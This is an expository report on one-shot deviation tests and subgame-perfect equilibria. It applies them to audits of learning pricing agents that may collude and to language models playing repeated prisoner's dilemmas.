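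This game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, at least when the agents don't randomize. If agent 1 never stops from some point on, agent 2 does best never to stop either, but then agent 1 would rather stop. If there is always a later turn on which agent 1 would stop, agent 2 does best to stop just before that turn, but then agent 1 would rather wait. A designer who requires subgame perfection may therefore be asking for something impossible, even though some strategies pass every one-shot test.

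Both kinds coincide with full subgame perfection when payoffs are lower semi-continuous, meaning that an agent loses almost no payoff by cutting off an infinite plan late enough. Passing forever violates this condition, because agent 2 gets 2 from the full plan and only 1 from every shortened one. Borrowing forever and "Always 1" under long-run averages violate it in the same way.

Games in which each player tries to reach a target as quickly as possible satisfy the condition, as do discounted games with bounded payoffs. *Constrained existence problem for weak subgame perfect equilibria with omega-regular Boolean objectives* (2018) adds games in which a player wins by reaching a target at any time. Later play cannot undo that win, whereas a player who must avoid something forever to win could still lose.

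*On the existence of weak subgame perfect equilibria* suggests that resistance to finitely many changes may be enough in practice. A supervisor could punish each deviation with a small fixed probability, so that an agent that deviates forever is certain to be punished eventually. A single fine would not change the agent's long-run average, so the fines would have to be repeated. If the supervisor fines one in a hundred deviations from "always 0", any fine above 100 outweighs the gain from always picking 1.

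An auditor who cannot rely on one-shot tests can also check longer deviations directly. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, show how to do this for strategies that a finite-state machine can represent. Their method follows two paths through the graph at once, one on which every player keeps to the strategies and one on which a single player deviates any number of times. It then searches for a pair of paths in which that player gains by deviating. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the machine, for both discounted sums and long-run averages.

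Designing an equilibrium is harder than checking one. In *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games*, Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2021) proved that a computer can always decide whether a game with long-run average payoffs has a subgame-perfect equilibrium whose payoffs fall within given limits. They later showed that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

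Abramsky and Winschel (2018), in *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting*, prove a one-deviation principle with no continuity condition on payoffs, which seems at first to contradict the counterexamples. In one of their games, two players take turns, and whoever stops first gets 0 while the other gets 1. They show that the strategies "player A always stops" and "player B always continues" form an equilibrium. If A continues once, B continues too, and A then stops and still gets 0.

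Player A might do better by never stopping, but the game assigns no payoff to endless play. Abramsky and Winschel consider only strategies that end the game from every position, and they define subgame perfection itself by comparing single steps. Their theorem holds because these definitions exclude deviations to endless play. If endless play gave A a payoff of even 0.5, the strategy would still pass each one-step test, but A would gain by continuing forever.

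### Pricing agents trained on an average

Long-run averages can serve as training objectives. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained pairs of agents solely to maximise average profit in a two-firm market. The game builds on one that Calvano and colleagues had used to study simpler learning agents. The agents cannot communicate, but each sees both firms' last prices and can choose any price within a fixed range, so profits are bounded.

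Frick avoids a discount factor partly because a pricing round may last only minutes or hours. A factor of 0.99 per half hour would make a profit one year away practically worthless. The agents also use neural networks, which can't represent every strategy. Among the strategies they can represent, one may do better after some price histories and another after others, so maximising discounted profit does not always identify a best strategy.

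The training method, soft actor-critic, uses two kinds of network. The critic estimates the value of each price given the last prices, and the actor learns to choose prices with high estimated values while keeping some randomness for exploration. The critic's values are differential, meaning that they count profit relative to the average, so training can take account of a one-round gain that would vanish in the average.

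Frick trained 100 pairs of agents for 50,000 rounds each, which would take about six years at one round per hour. On average, profits ended up 30 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out whether punishments supported these profits, Frick froze the agents' networks, removed the randomness from their prices and let play settle for 50 rounds. Frick then forced one agent to switch for one round to the price that would earn it the most against its rival's last price. Both agents then returned to their learned strategies, and Frick compared the 100 rounds starting with the deviation to what would have happened without it.

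The deviation was unprofitable in 36 percent of the tests (95 percent confidence interval: 30 to 43 percent), based on undiscounted profits over the 100 rounds. Frick's abstract describes this figure as a share of simulations, but it counts each agent in each pair separately. The share of pairs in which both agents passed can't be higher than 36 percent and may well be lower.

An agent can pass the test without having learned to punish. After 10,000 rounds of training, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41 percent of deviations were unprofitable. The share fell to 29 percent at 30,000 rounds and then rose again as some agents learned to keep prices high and punish deviations. Among the agents that passed at the end, Frick found that prices typically fell sharply in the round after a deviation and then gradually rose again. About a fifth of the simulations with profitable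 deviations showed a similar response that was too weak to deter the deviation.

The gains from profitable deviations were usually tiny. Across all tests after 50,000 rounds, the median gain was 0.0029 percent, and three quarters of the gains were below 0.017 percent. These percentages look especially small because Frick spreads the effect of one deviation over 100 rounds. As a share of a single round's profit, the median gain is 0.29 percent and the upper quartile is 1.7 percent. The mean is about 6 percent of a round's profit, so a few agents must have been much easier to exploit.

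Frick also tested a longer deviation, in which the agent held the deviating price for five rounds. Of the deviations that were unprofitable for one round, 83 percent remained unprofitable, and the exceptions gained only hundredths of a percent. This is useful evidence against simple repeated undercutting. It doesn't rule out better plans, because the deviating agent didn't adjust its price to its rival's response. All the tests began from settled play, so they also leave out most off-path histories.

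### The auditor's choice of discount factor

Although the agents don't discount profits, Frick also evaluated the deviations at δ = 0.95 to allow comparison with the earlier pricing experiments. By this measure, even the profitable deviations typically gained at most about 1 percent. In the study's worked example, a deviation that raises profit by 20 percent for one round and provokes no response gains 1 percent at δ = 0.95. Averaged over 100 rounds without discounting, the gain is 0.2 percent, and it shrinks further as the number of rounds grows. An owner who could repeat the deviation every round without a response would earn 20 percent more.

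The discount factor can also decide whether a deviation pays at all. Suppose a price cut raises an agent's profit by 20 percent of its normal level in the first round, and the rival's punishment then lowers it by 15 percent in the second round and 7 percent in the third. The discounted sum of these changes is

20 − 15δ − 7δ².

The agent fails the test at δ = 0.9, where the sum is 0.83, and passes at δ = 0.95, where it is −0.57. At δ = 0 only the immediate gain counts, so the agent fails if any price cut would raise its current profit. At the other extreme, under a long-run average, the gain is zero for every deviation after which prices recover, whether or not the rival punishes it.

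Many of Frick's results are sensitive to this choice, because half of the total gains lay between −0.17 and 1.7 percent of one round's profit. A small change in δ could change the sign of the gain for some of these agents. An auditor should therefore report the size of the gains and the range of δ for which they are positive, along with the share of agents that pass.

Frick says it isn't entirely fair to judge these agents by discounted profit, since they didn't learn to maximise it. But an audit should use the owner's discount factor. If prices change every hour and the owner discounts profits by 5 percent a year, δ is about 0.999994. At δ = 0.95 per hour, a profit one week away has a weight of about 0.0002, which few owners would consider reasonable.

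For such a patient owner, the undiscounted total is a better guide than the result at δ = 0.95, if the 100 rounds cover the whole response. When prices return to their old level, a deviation at δ close to 1 is profitable if the total is positive and unprofitable if it is negative. In some of Frick's runs, prices can instead settle at a second, lower level. In one such run, prices gradually returned to their high level after small deviations, but larger ones left both agents near the competitive price. After those larger deviations, the loss continues beyond the 100 rounds, so the measured total understates a patient owner's loss.

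## Agents that cannot see or remember the whole history

The one-shot deviation test can miss a better plan in a two-round game if the agent forgets what it has done, even when nothing is wrong with how it values payoffs.

### Two rounds that look the same

Suppose an agent chooses A or B in each of two rounds and then receives a single payoff: 1 for AA, 2 for BB, and 0 for one of each. It keeps no record and cannot tell the rounds apart, so it has to follow the same rule in both. "Always A" earns 1. Changing the action in either round alone produces one A and one B, which earns 0, so "always A" passes the one-shot deviation test even though "always B" would earn 2.

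If the agent has a memory, its strategy must contain an action for round 1, one for round 2 after A, and one for round 2 after B. "Always A" still passes in round 1 and after A. It fails after B, because following it leads to BA and a payoff of 0, while switching to B gives 2. If the designer changes the rule to prescribe B after B, the strategy fails in round 1 instead, because choosing B there now leads to BB.

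The forgetful agent lacks perfect recall. An agent has perfect recall if, whenever it acts, it still knows everything it knew earlier and every action it has taken. Knowing the round number is not enough. If an agent knows it is in round 2 but has forgotten its first action, the strategy "A in both rounds" still passes every test. The agent is like two agents that share a payoff and could gain only by changing their actions together.

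Small adjustments to the rule don't lead to the better plan either. If the forgetful agent chooses B with probability q in each round, its expected payoff is (1−q)² + 2q². This falls from 1 at q = 0 to 2/3 at q = 1/3, and exceeds 1 only when q is above 2/3. A training method that improves the rule in small steps from any q below 1/3 will therefore end up at "always A".

Piccione and Rubinstein opened a debate about such agents with *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). In their example, an absent-minded driver passes two identical exits. The payoff is 0 for leaving at the first, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both. If the driver can't randomise, the best plan is to drive on, since a plan to leave always takes the first exit. But on reaching an exit, the driver may think it equally likely to be either one, so leaving seems to have an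 expected payoff of 2, and the driver wants to abandon the plan despite having learned nothing unexpected.

In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry argued that a driver at one exit controls only the choice made there and must take the choice at the other exit as given. Changing only the choice at the current exit is a one-shot deviation. If the driver can randomise, the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Under this plan, a driver at an exit is at the first one with probability 3/5, and leaving and continuing both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so the plan passes the test. "Always A" in the two-round game also passes, although it isn't the best plan. For an absent-minded agent, passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a plan to be best, and an auditor has to compare complete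 rules.

An owner with a log of past actions has perfect recall even if the agent does not. The owner could override the agent in round 1, read in the log that the first action was B, and override the agent again. The test with memory is therefore the right one for the owner's incentives.

### Beliefs about what others have seen

An agent with a perfect memory may still not see what the others do. For example, a firm whose rivals give secret discounts sees only its own sales, which also fall when demand is weak. Game theorists call it private monitoring when each player receives its own signal of what the others did.

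Noisy signals cause less trouble if everyone sees the same ones. When strategies depend only on these public signals, the auditor can run the ordinary test after each possible record of signals instead of each history of actions. Such equilibria are called perfect public equilibria. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues note in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) that agents that also take their own hidden actions into account can reach a larger set of payoffs, but they no longer share all the relevant knowledge about the past.

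When signals are private, the value of an action depends on what the partner will do next, which depends on what the partner has seen. The agent can't observe this, so the test has to use the agent's beliefs about it. Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth extended the principle to this case in *The One-Shot-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality* (1996). An agent passes the test if, after every private record of its own actions and signals, it expects to earn at least as much from following its strategy as from changing only the current action. If the agent has perfect recall and its beliefs are consistent over time, passing also rules out gains from longer deviations. Infinite games still need a further condition, such as continuity at infinity.

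An example shows what can go wrong if the beliefs do not fit together. An agent can pay 1 for the right to bet that a hidden card is red. The bet wins 3 if the card is red and loses 3 if it is black. The agent starts out 90 percent sure that the card is red, but its strategy is not to pay and, if it has paid, not to bet. Suppose the auditor assigns it a belief of only 10 percent in red after it has paid. Betting is then worth −2.4, so refusing to bet passes the test. Paying without betting loses 1, so refusing to pay passes too. Yet at the start, paying and then betting is worth

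−1 + 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.4.

Paying reveals nothing about the card, so the belief should have stayed at 90 percent, and refusing to bet would then have failed the test. Perea's *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* (2002) showed that the exact requirement is consistent updating. If some choice of the agent's own actions could lead from one record to a later one with positive probability, the agent must derive its later beliefs from its earlier ones by Bayes' rule. This applies even to records the agent reaches only by departing from its own strategy, as it does here by paying.

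Bayes' rule does not determine what an agent should believe after an event that had probability zero, such as a defection by a partner that was certain to cooperate. Sequential equilibrium, which Kreps and Wilson introduced in 1982, covers these cases. The auditor assumes that agents make every possible mistake with some tiny probability, works out beliefs by Bayes' rule, and then lets these probabilities shrink to zero. The auditor may decide which mistakes are more likely, but has to apply the same assumption after every record. In a sequential equilibrium, beliefs can be derived in this way, and every agent's strategy is a best response to the others after every private record, given those beliefs.

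### A false alarm in the first round

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues give an example with two states. Each agent gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Each agent receives a private signal, c or d, about whether the other cooperated or defected. Both start by cooperating. Afterwards, an agent cooperates if its own last action matched its signal and defects otherwise. If the signals are always right, this rule is win-stay lose-shift, and with these payoffs it passes every test when δ is at least 1/2.

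Now let the signals be wrong occasionally, but only after mutual cooperation. Say that each agent has a 1 percent chance of seeing a false d, that this never happens to both at once, and that δ is 0.9. The agents also don't learn their payoffs until play ends, because a payoff of 4 would expose the false signal. The state-by-state equations then give agent 1 these discounted average payoffs:

| | Agent 2 is about to cooperate | Agent 2 is about to defect |
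|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates now** | 3.94 | 3.37 |
| **Agent 1 defects now** | 3.87 | 3.75 |

Agent 1 does better by cooperating if it is more than about 84 percent sure that agent 2 is about to cooperate, and by defecting if it is less sure. The auditor runs the test by comparing agent 1's belief after each private record with this threshold.

| Agent 1's latest experience | Belief that agent 2 will cooperate | The rule prescribes | Result |
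|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated and saw c | 99% | Cooperate | passes |
| Cooperated in round 1 and saw d | 100% | Defect | fails |
| Cooperated and saw c, then cooperated and saw d | 49% | Defect | passes |
| Defected and saw c | 0% | Defect | passes |
| Defected and saw d | 100% | Cooperate | passes |

Agent 2 is certain to cooperate in round 1, so if agent 1 sees a d, it must be a false alarm. Agent 2 saw nothing unusual and will cooperate again, so agent 1 should ignore the signal. In round 2, a d has two explanations, which are about equally likely. It may be another false alarm, or agent 2 may have seen a false d in round 1 and be retaliating. If agent 2 is retaliating, it will defect again, so agent 1 does better by defecting too.

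If signals were never wrong, a d in round 1 would prove that agent 2 had defected, and retaliation would be right. If there is even a tiny chance of a false alarm, the d must be one, because agent 2's strategy rules out a defection in round 1.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that the two strategies are not a sequential equilibrium. They are not a Nash equilibrium either, because the failure occurs after a record that arises 1 percent of the time. The gain from ignoring the false alarm is only 0.07 when the alarm occurs, and about 0.0006 measured from the start of the game.

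Yet no rule with one round of memory does better against this partner. Such a rule must treat every d that follows cooperation the same way. If agent 1 always ignored it, the first false d on agent 2's side would make agent 2 defect forever. Agent 1 would then get 0 in every later round, and its expected average would be 3.67 instead of 3.94. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues show that learning agents that start close enough to such a restricted equilibrium can settle there, even though an agent with a longer memory could improve on it. Extra memory can also matter when agents see every action, as it did for Llama 3.3 in Pal and colleagues' study.

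### Tracking sets of beliefs

Private records get longer every round, so an auditor can't check them all one by one. Phelan and Skrzypacz solved this problem for finite-state strategies in *Beliefs and Private Monitoring* (2012). If the partner's strategy has finitely many states, an agent can predict the partner's later play using only a belief about the partner's current state, rather than about everything the partner has seen.

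For each of the agent's states, the method collects every belief about the partner's state that some private record could produce. It starts with the beliefs in round 1, updates them by Bayes' rule for every signal the agent might receive, and adds the results to the sets. It repeats this until the sets stop growing or approach a limit. Because expected payoffs are linear in beliefs, the auditor only has to run the test at the most extreme beliefs in each set. If the strategy passes there, it also passes at every belief in between.

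In the example, agent 1's beliefs lie between 99 and 100 percent when the rule requires it to cooperate, so that state passes the test. When the rule requires it to defect, its beliefs range from 0 to 100 percent, and the test fails at the upper end.

Phelan and Skrzypacz also determine whether a strategy could become an equilibrium if the agents' initial states were drawn at random, possibly with correlation. A random start would not make this strategy an equilibrium. After a round in which agent 1 defected and saw d, it knows that agent 2 will cooperate next. A false alarm in the following round then recreates the failure from round 1.

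A designer could fix this by letting the agents forgive a d that comes right after a fresh start. But if both agents adopted the new rule, signals would no longer indicate the same things about what the other agent will do, so the auditor would have to recalculate all the values and beliefs.

### When a short record is enough

A short memory is enough if it contains everything that affects later play. Suppose two competing pricing policies each set prices using only last round's public prices. Those prices are a complete state because they determine what both policies will do from then on, whatever happened earlier. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues use the same fact for longer records. If all agents act on the last ℓ rounds of observed actions, the possible records of those rounds form a complete and finite set of states. An owner with a complete log can't do better than one who knows only the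 current state, so the usual state-by-state check is enough.

The record is insufficient if it omits something that the partner's behaviour depends on. Suppose the partner follows the two-round punishment rule in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but the agent remembers only the last round. After a round of mutual defection, the agent cannot tell whether the partner is about to defect again or return to cooperation. At δ = 0.9, the agent should defect in the first case and cooperate in the second. No rule based on the last round alone can do both, so no amount of training will make the agent follow the two-round punishment rule.

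Summaries can cause the same problem by dropping the order of events. "You defected once in ten rounds" is accurate whether the defection happened in round 3 or round 10, but against a partner that plays tit for tat, only a defection in round 10 would bring retaliation in round 11. If each agent writes its own summary, neither knows what the other's summary contains. The auditor then has to account for each agent's beliefs about the other's summary, as with private signals, even though both agents saw every action.

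If both agents' records depend only on the actions they observed, and in a way the auditor knows, the auditor can avoid this by testing at full histories. The auditor then treats the agent's rule as a strategy that gives the same answer after many different histories. If the rule passes at every history, nobody could gain by deviating, even with a complete log. If it fails, the test may have found a gain that the agent's owner could collect but the agent itself never could.

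### Language models and the format of their memory

A language model can act differently on two records of the same history, even when both are complete, because it responds to how the history is presented as well as to its content. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with this report's usual payoffs. They showed each model the full history either as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics such as cooperation rates and total payoffs. Two copies of the same model played each other 30 times in each format.

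The format had a modest effect. The largest difference in cooperation between any two formats was 6.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.0 for DeepSeek V3.2. Only GPT-5.2's difference was statistically significant. Gemini's was larger, but its play varied too much between runs to rule out chance. By comparison, rewriting GPT-5.2's role instructions from prose into a bulleted list, with nearly the same content, lowered cooperation by 75.2 points.

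These averages may understate how much format matters off path. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in about 98 percent of rounds under the prose instructions also used in the memory tests, so they rarely had a defection to react to. Ye and colleagues also ran the models against four fixed opponents, including one that always defects and one that acts at random. Adding statistics to the written-out history changed Claude Haiku's cooperation by 11.4 points on average against these opponents, but by only 2.3 points against its own copy. Gemini showed the opposite pattern in several comparisons, so neither kind of opponent is reliably the harder test. In an earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) caution that finding no significant effect doesn't prove robustness, and advise researchers to decide before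 the experiment which changes would count against their claim.

All four formats kept the whole history. Cutting it short can have a much larger effect. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models between 0 and 80 rounds of history in four games. The models knew that each game was very likely to continue after every round, typically with a 99 percent chance. Longer records reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 percent of the time when it saw two rounds, 36 percent when it saw five and 21 percent when it saw 80. An auditor who tested this model with a two-round window would learn little about how it behaves with a longer one.

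Five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma at every record length from 1 to 80. Their records contained almost no defections, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to a defection 40 rounds earlier.

To separate the effect of the record's length from that of its content, Liu and colleagues used the Trust Game, another two-player game in which the agents do well if both cooperate. They kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested, evidently because the models had been reacting to old defections, which a shorter window would have hidden. The experiment measured only how the models played, so it doesn't establish whether deviating would have raised an agent's payoff under either record.

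Liu and colleagues also paired agents that saw two rounds with agents that saw 80. In the Trust Game, the short-memory copy of Llama 4 Scout cooperated 28 points more often than its long-memory partner. An auditor testing the incentives of such a pair needs the full 80-round record as the state, because the long-memory agent may still be reacting to a defection that the short-memory agent can no longer see.

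## The forced price cut in Q-learning pricing agents

Frick's test of pricing agents follows the design of an earlier experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, they trained simpler agents, forced one to cut its price for a single round, and recorded what both did next.

The experiment was meant to explain why learning agents charge high prices. Most earlier simulation studies had reported only prices. In a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, learning agents kept prices above the competitive level even when they had no memory and so could not punish a rival. Those agents may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore call high prices collusion only when rewards and punishments sustain them.

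### Two sellers and 15 prices

Two sellers set prices at the same time in every round, and each unit costs 1 to supply. The share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

e^((2−p₁)/0.25) / (1 + e^((2−p₁)/0.25) + e^((2−p₂)/0.25)).

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither seller. Under this formula, known as logit demand, a seller that undercuts its rival attracts many of the rival's customers but not all. If the market opened only once, both sellers would charge about 1.47 in equilibrium and earn 0.223 each. Their combined profit would be highest if both charged about 1.93, earning 0.338 each. The agents choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

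Each agent learns by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. Here a situation, or state, is the pair of prices from the last round, so the agent's table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, p) estimates the discounted total profit from charging p in state s and choosing the best prices afterwards. After every round, the agent updates the one entry it has just used:

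new Q(s, p) = (1−α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next state).

In the main experiment, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. In each round the agent either charges the price with the highest estimate or explores by picking a price at random. The chance of exploring is 67 percent after 100,000 rounds and 2 percent after a million.

A single Q-learner in an unchanging environment is guaranteed to find the best strategy under certain conditions. Two agents that learn at the same time have no such guarantee, because each keeps changing the other's environment. Calvano and colleagues ended a session once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds, and then checked what the agents had learned. Learning typically took between several hundred thousand and several million rounds.

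Over 1,000 sessions, average profits were 85 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Prices settled at constant values in 64 percent of sessions and cycled in the rest. When the experimenters lowered δ to 0.35, the profit figure fell to 16 percent, close to the 12 percent that the coarse price grid alone could produce. Agents without memory also earned only slightly more than the grid would explain.

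### Forcing one price cut

The test has five steps.

1. Freeze both agents' strategies.
2. Start from the prices on which the pair has settled. If the prices cycle, repeat the test from every point of the cycle and average the results.
3. Force one agent to charge a lower price for one round. In the main version this is the price that earns the most in that round against the rival's usual price.
4. Let both agents follow their learned strategies again, and record their prices until they settle.
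5. Compare the forced agent's discounted profit with what it would have earned without the cut.

The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. The rival lowered its price in the next round. Both prices then rose gradually and, in most cases, returned to their old level after five to seven rounds.

In the sessions where both agents had settled on 1.78, each earned about 0.32 per round by the demand formula. An agent forced down to 1.58 earned about 0.03 more in that round. The rival then cut its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, while the forced agent charged about 1.55 and earned about 0.07 less than usual. This loss already exceeded the gain from the deviation, and profits stayed low while prices recovered. Overall, the deviation reduced the agent's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent. At δ = 0.95, a single round makes up 5 percent of the discounted total, so the reduction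 equals 60 to 80 percent of one round's profit.

Calvano and colleagues repeated the test with every possible price cut. The rival's response hardly depended on the size of the cut. When they forced one agent to cut its price only from 1.78 to 1.74, both agents lowered their prices to about 1.55 in the next round, far below the forced price. They regard this overshooting as important evidence of punishment, since a system that merely drifted back to its resting point would have moved up from 1.74.

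Overshooting rules out a smooth drift, but it could still occur for no strategic reason, because neighbouring states in a table of 225 separate states can lead to very different prices. Calvano and colleagues observe that the severity of the response varies "rather capriciously" with the distance from the usual prices. Their comparison across training settings is better evidence of a strategic response. Profits tended to be higher in settings where the rival responded more harshly to a cut, with a correlation of 0.76.

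No pair learned grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues explain that exploration would soon have set off the permanent punishment, so only agents that could restart cooperation could keep prices high during training. In 92 percent of sessions, prices returned to their usual level from all 225 states, including those that arise only if both agents deviate.

The pattern is less reliable in other markets. When another firm entered and left at random, punishments were mild and a sizable share of deviations were profitable. Zexin Ye (2025) studied Q-learning agents that observe changes in demand and found that they punish deviations effectively at high discount factors but return to high prices abruptly rather than gradually.

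### How far the agents were from equilibrium

The forced cut tests only deviations from the settled prices. Because the experimenters knew both strategies in full, they could also check whether each agent was playing a best response to its rival. They measured any shortfall as a "Q-loss", the percentage of its payoff that an agent loses by not choosing the best price.

To calculate it, they held the rival's frozen strategy fixed and replaced the agent's learned estimates with true values. Write σ(s) for the agent's own price in state s and r(s) for the rival's. If the agent charges p, the next state is s′ = (p, r(s)), and the value of charging p is

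Q(s, p) = profit from p against r(s) + δQ(s′, σ(s′)).

The Q-loss in state s is the percentage difference between the highest Q(s, p) and Q(s, σ(s)), so it measures the gain from the best one-shot deviation.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the procedure this way, but the description in the 2020 article is ambiguous. It starts from an equation in which the agent chooses the best price in every later round. According to the article, fixing the rival's strategy turns this into a system of linear equations. But an equation that contains a maximum isn't linear, so the agent's own later prices must be fixed too, as in the formula above. If the experimenters kept the maximum, Q-loss measures the loss from one mistake followed by the best price in every later round.

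If Q-loss is calculated with later prices that follow the agent's own strategy, a Q-loss of zero at every on-path state only means that the agent passes the on-path test, which doesn't establish a Nash equilibrium. If it is calculated with optimal later prices, a Q-loss of zero at those states does establish one, because an agent that makes no mistake in any state it reaches earns as much as possible. In both cases, a Q-loss of zero in all 225 states establishes that the agent's strategy is a best response after every history.

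Calvano and colleagues classified 50.5 percent of sessions as Nash equilibria. The share was 67 percent among sessions with constant prices and 2.5 percent among those with cycles of three rounds or more. Subgame-perfect equilibria were very rare. The average Q-loss was 0.2 percent on path and 1.8 percent over all states. Sessions classified as Nash equilibria did no better off path, and their average over all states was also 1.8 percent.

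These percentages look small partly because they are shares of a discounted total worth 20 rounds of profit. As shares of one round's profit, they are about 4 percent on path and 36 percent over all states. Calvano and colleagues conclude that an opponent could gain very little by exploiting the trained agents. The low on-path figure supports this conclusion only if no plan lasting more than one round leads to states with larger gains. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated exact best responses for their own replication and found such plans in nearly every pair of agents.

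### Price wars after a price rise

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that price wars also follow when one agent raises its price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed this with 1,024 pairs of agents. They forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level for one round, and in 960 pairs the rival cut its price in response, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51.

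Sellers have no need to deter a rival from raising its price. According to the demand formula, an agent that alone raises its price from 1.78 to the monopoly price loses about a fifth of its profit in that round, even if the rival does nothing, and the rival gains customers. A human cartel would be unlikely to start a price war over this. Epivent and Lambin also found that agents can settle on outcomes worse than the one-round equilibrium and then penalise deviations from those, so the supposed punishment preserves an outcome that is bad for both sellers. These findings suggest that the agents respond to any unfamiliar prices, whether or not anyone has tried to take advantage of them.

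Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) reply in *Algorithmic collusion* that punishing price rises is compatible with collusion, since even grim trigger does so. Abreu's simple penal codes support this reply, because they also punish all of a player's deviations in the same way and can still be subgame perfect. Epivent and Lambin accept that the behaviour is possible in equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues in turn call it "puzzling" that agents that learn purely by trial and error should come to punish higher prices.

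Whether a price cut is profitable depends only on what happens after the cut, so the agents' response to price rises does not change the result of the one-shot deviation test. That response does weaken the claim that the agents cut their prices *because* a rival has undercut them. An auditor who wants to make that claim should also force a price rise.

The forced agent's losses don't always come from its rival. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, showed that agents can learn to sustain high prices through "self-punishment", in which an agent that cuts its price then charges unprofitable prices regardless of what its rival does. The deviation would look unprofitable in the forced-cut test, but the agent's owner could avoid the loss by overriding the agent for a few more rounds.

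### The same pattern without an equilibrium

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, object that a price cut, a response and a return to high prices do not show that the strategies form an equilibrium. To make every strategy easy to examine, they reduced the market to two prices, the competitive 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93. The profits then form a prisoner's dilemma.

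| | Agent 2 charges 1.93 | Agent 2 charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 charges 1.93** | 0.338, 0.338 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| **Agent 1 charges 1.47** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

In their counterexample, the agents choose their next prices as follows.

| Prices in the last round | Agent 1's next price | Agent 2's next price |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
| Only agent 1 low | Low | Low |
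| Only agent 2 low | High | High |
| Both low | High | High |

Suppose an experimenter forces agent 1 to charge the low price once. Agent 1 gains 0.030 in that round. In the next round both agents charge the low price and agent 1 loses 0.115, and then both return to the high price. The cut is unprofitable if δ is above about 0.27, and the prices look exactly like a punishment followed by renewed cooperation. Yet agent 2 could charge the low price in every round and earn 9 percent more than it does by cooperating, because agent 1 would not respond.

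An auditor should test both agents. In this example, the fault is obvious when the experimenter forces agent 2 to cut its price, because agent 1 does nothing. Den Boer and colleagues also recommend testing permanent price changes.

They then examined what Q-learning agents learn in the two-price market. Of the 256 possible pairs of strategies, only three are equilibria at δ = 0.95 once exploration has almost stopped: both agents always charge the low price, both play grim trigger, or both play win-stay lose-shift. In 1,000 simulations, 41 percent of pairs learned win-stay lose-shift, 2.4 percent learned grim trigger and 3.6 percent learned to always charge the low price. The remaining 53 percent were not in equilibrium. But both agents charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, which means much of the high pricing came from pairs that were not in an equilibrium that punishes deviations.

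Win-stay lose-shift does well here because a deviation gains only 0.030 and the following round of low prices loses 0.115. In this report's usual prisoner's dilemma, the two amounts are equal. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also found that the most successful Q-learning agents in a simplified market adopt win-stay lose-shift.

Den Boer and colleagues also object that the 2020 article relies on averages, which could hide many sessions with quite different price paths. The article reported how often deviations were unprofitable, but not how often the whole pattern occurred in a single session. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have since found that the rival cut its price in 1,013 of their 1,024 pairs, and that prices returned to their earlier level or cycle in 1,006. The deviation was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. The pattern is therefore common in individual pairs, but this does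 not answer the objection that pairs can show it without being in equilibrium.

Another criticism is that, at the discount factor used in training (δ = 0.95), collusion is practically worthless to the firms because the agents learn it so late. They need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, but all profits after round 165 together contribute less than 0.1 percent of the discounted total. In the first 165 rounds, the agents choose almost every price at random. Firms could still profit from collusion if they trained the agents in a simulation first, as Calvano and colleagues suggest, or if the owners were much more patient than δ = 0.95 implies.

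### Genuine and spurious collusion

Other researchers had found that Q-learning agents can settle on high prices even when punishment is impossible. In their 2023 article, Calvano and colleagues respond by distinguishing "genuine" collusion, where agents keep prices high because undercutting would provoke a costly response, from "spurious" collusion, where they are merely missing a chance to earn more.

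They trace spurious collusion to the way agents explore. Under "optimistic initialization", every entry in an agent's table starts far too high. Trying a price lowers its estimate, so the agent moves on to another price that still looks better. This continues until the estimates match the profits the agent has earned. The agent then has no reason to return to prices it has rejected, even if its rival has changed in the meantime. The agents in the 2020 experiment instead started from neutral estimates and explored at random.

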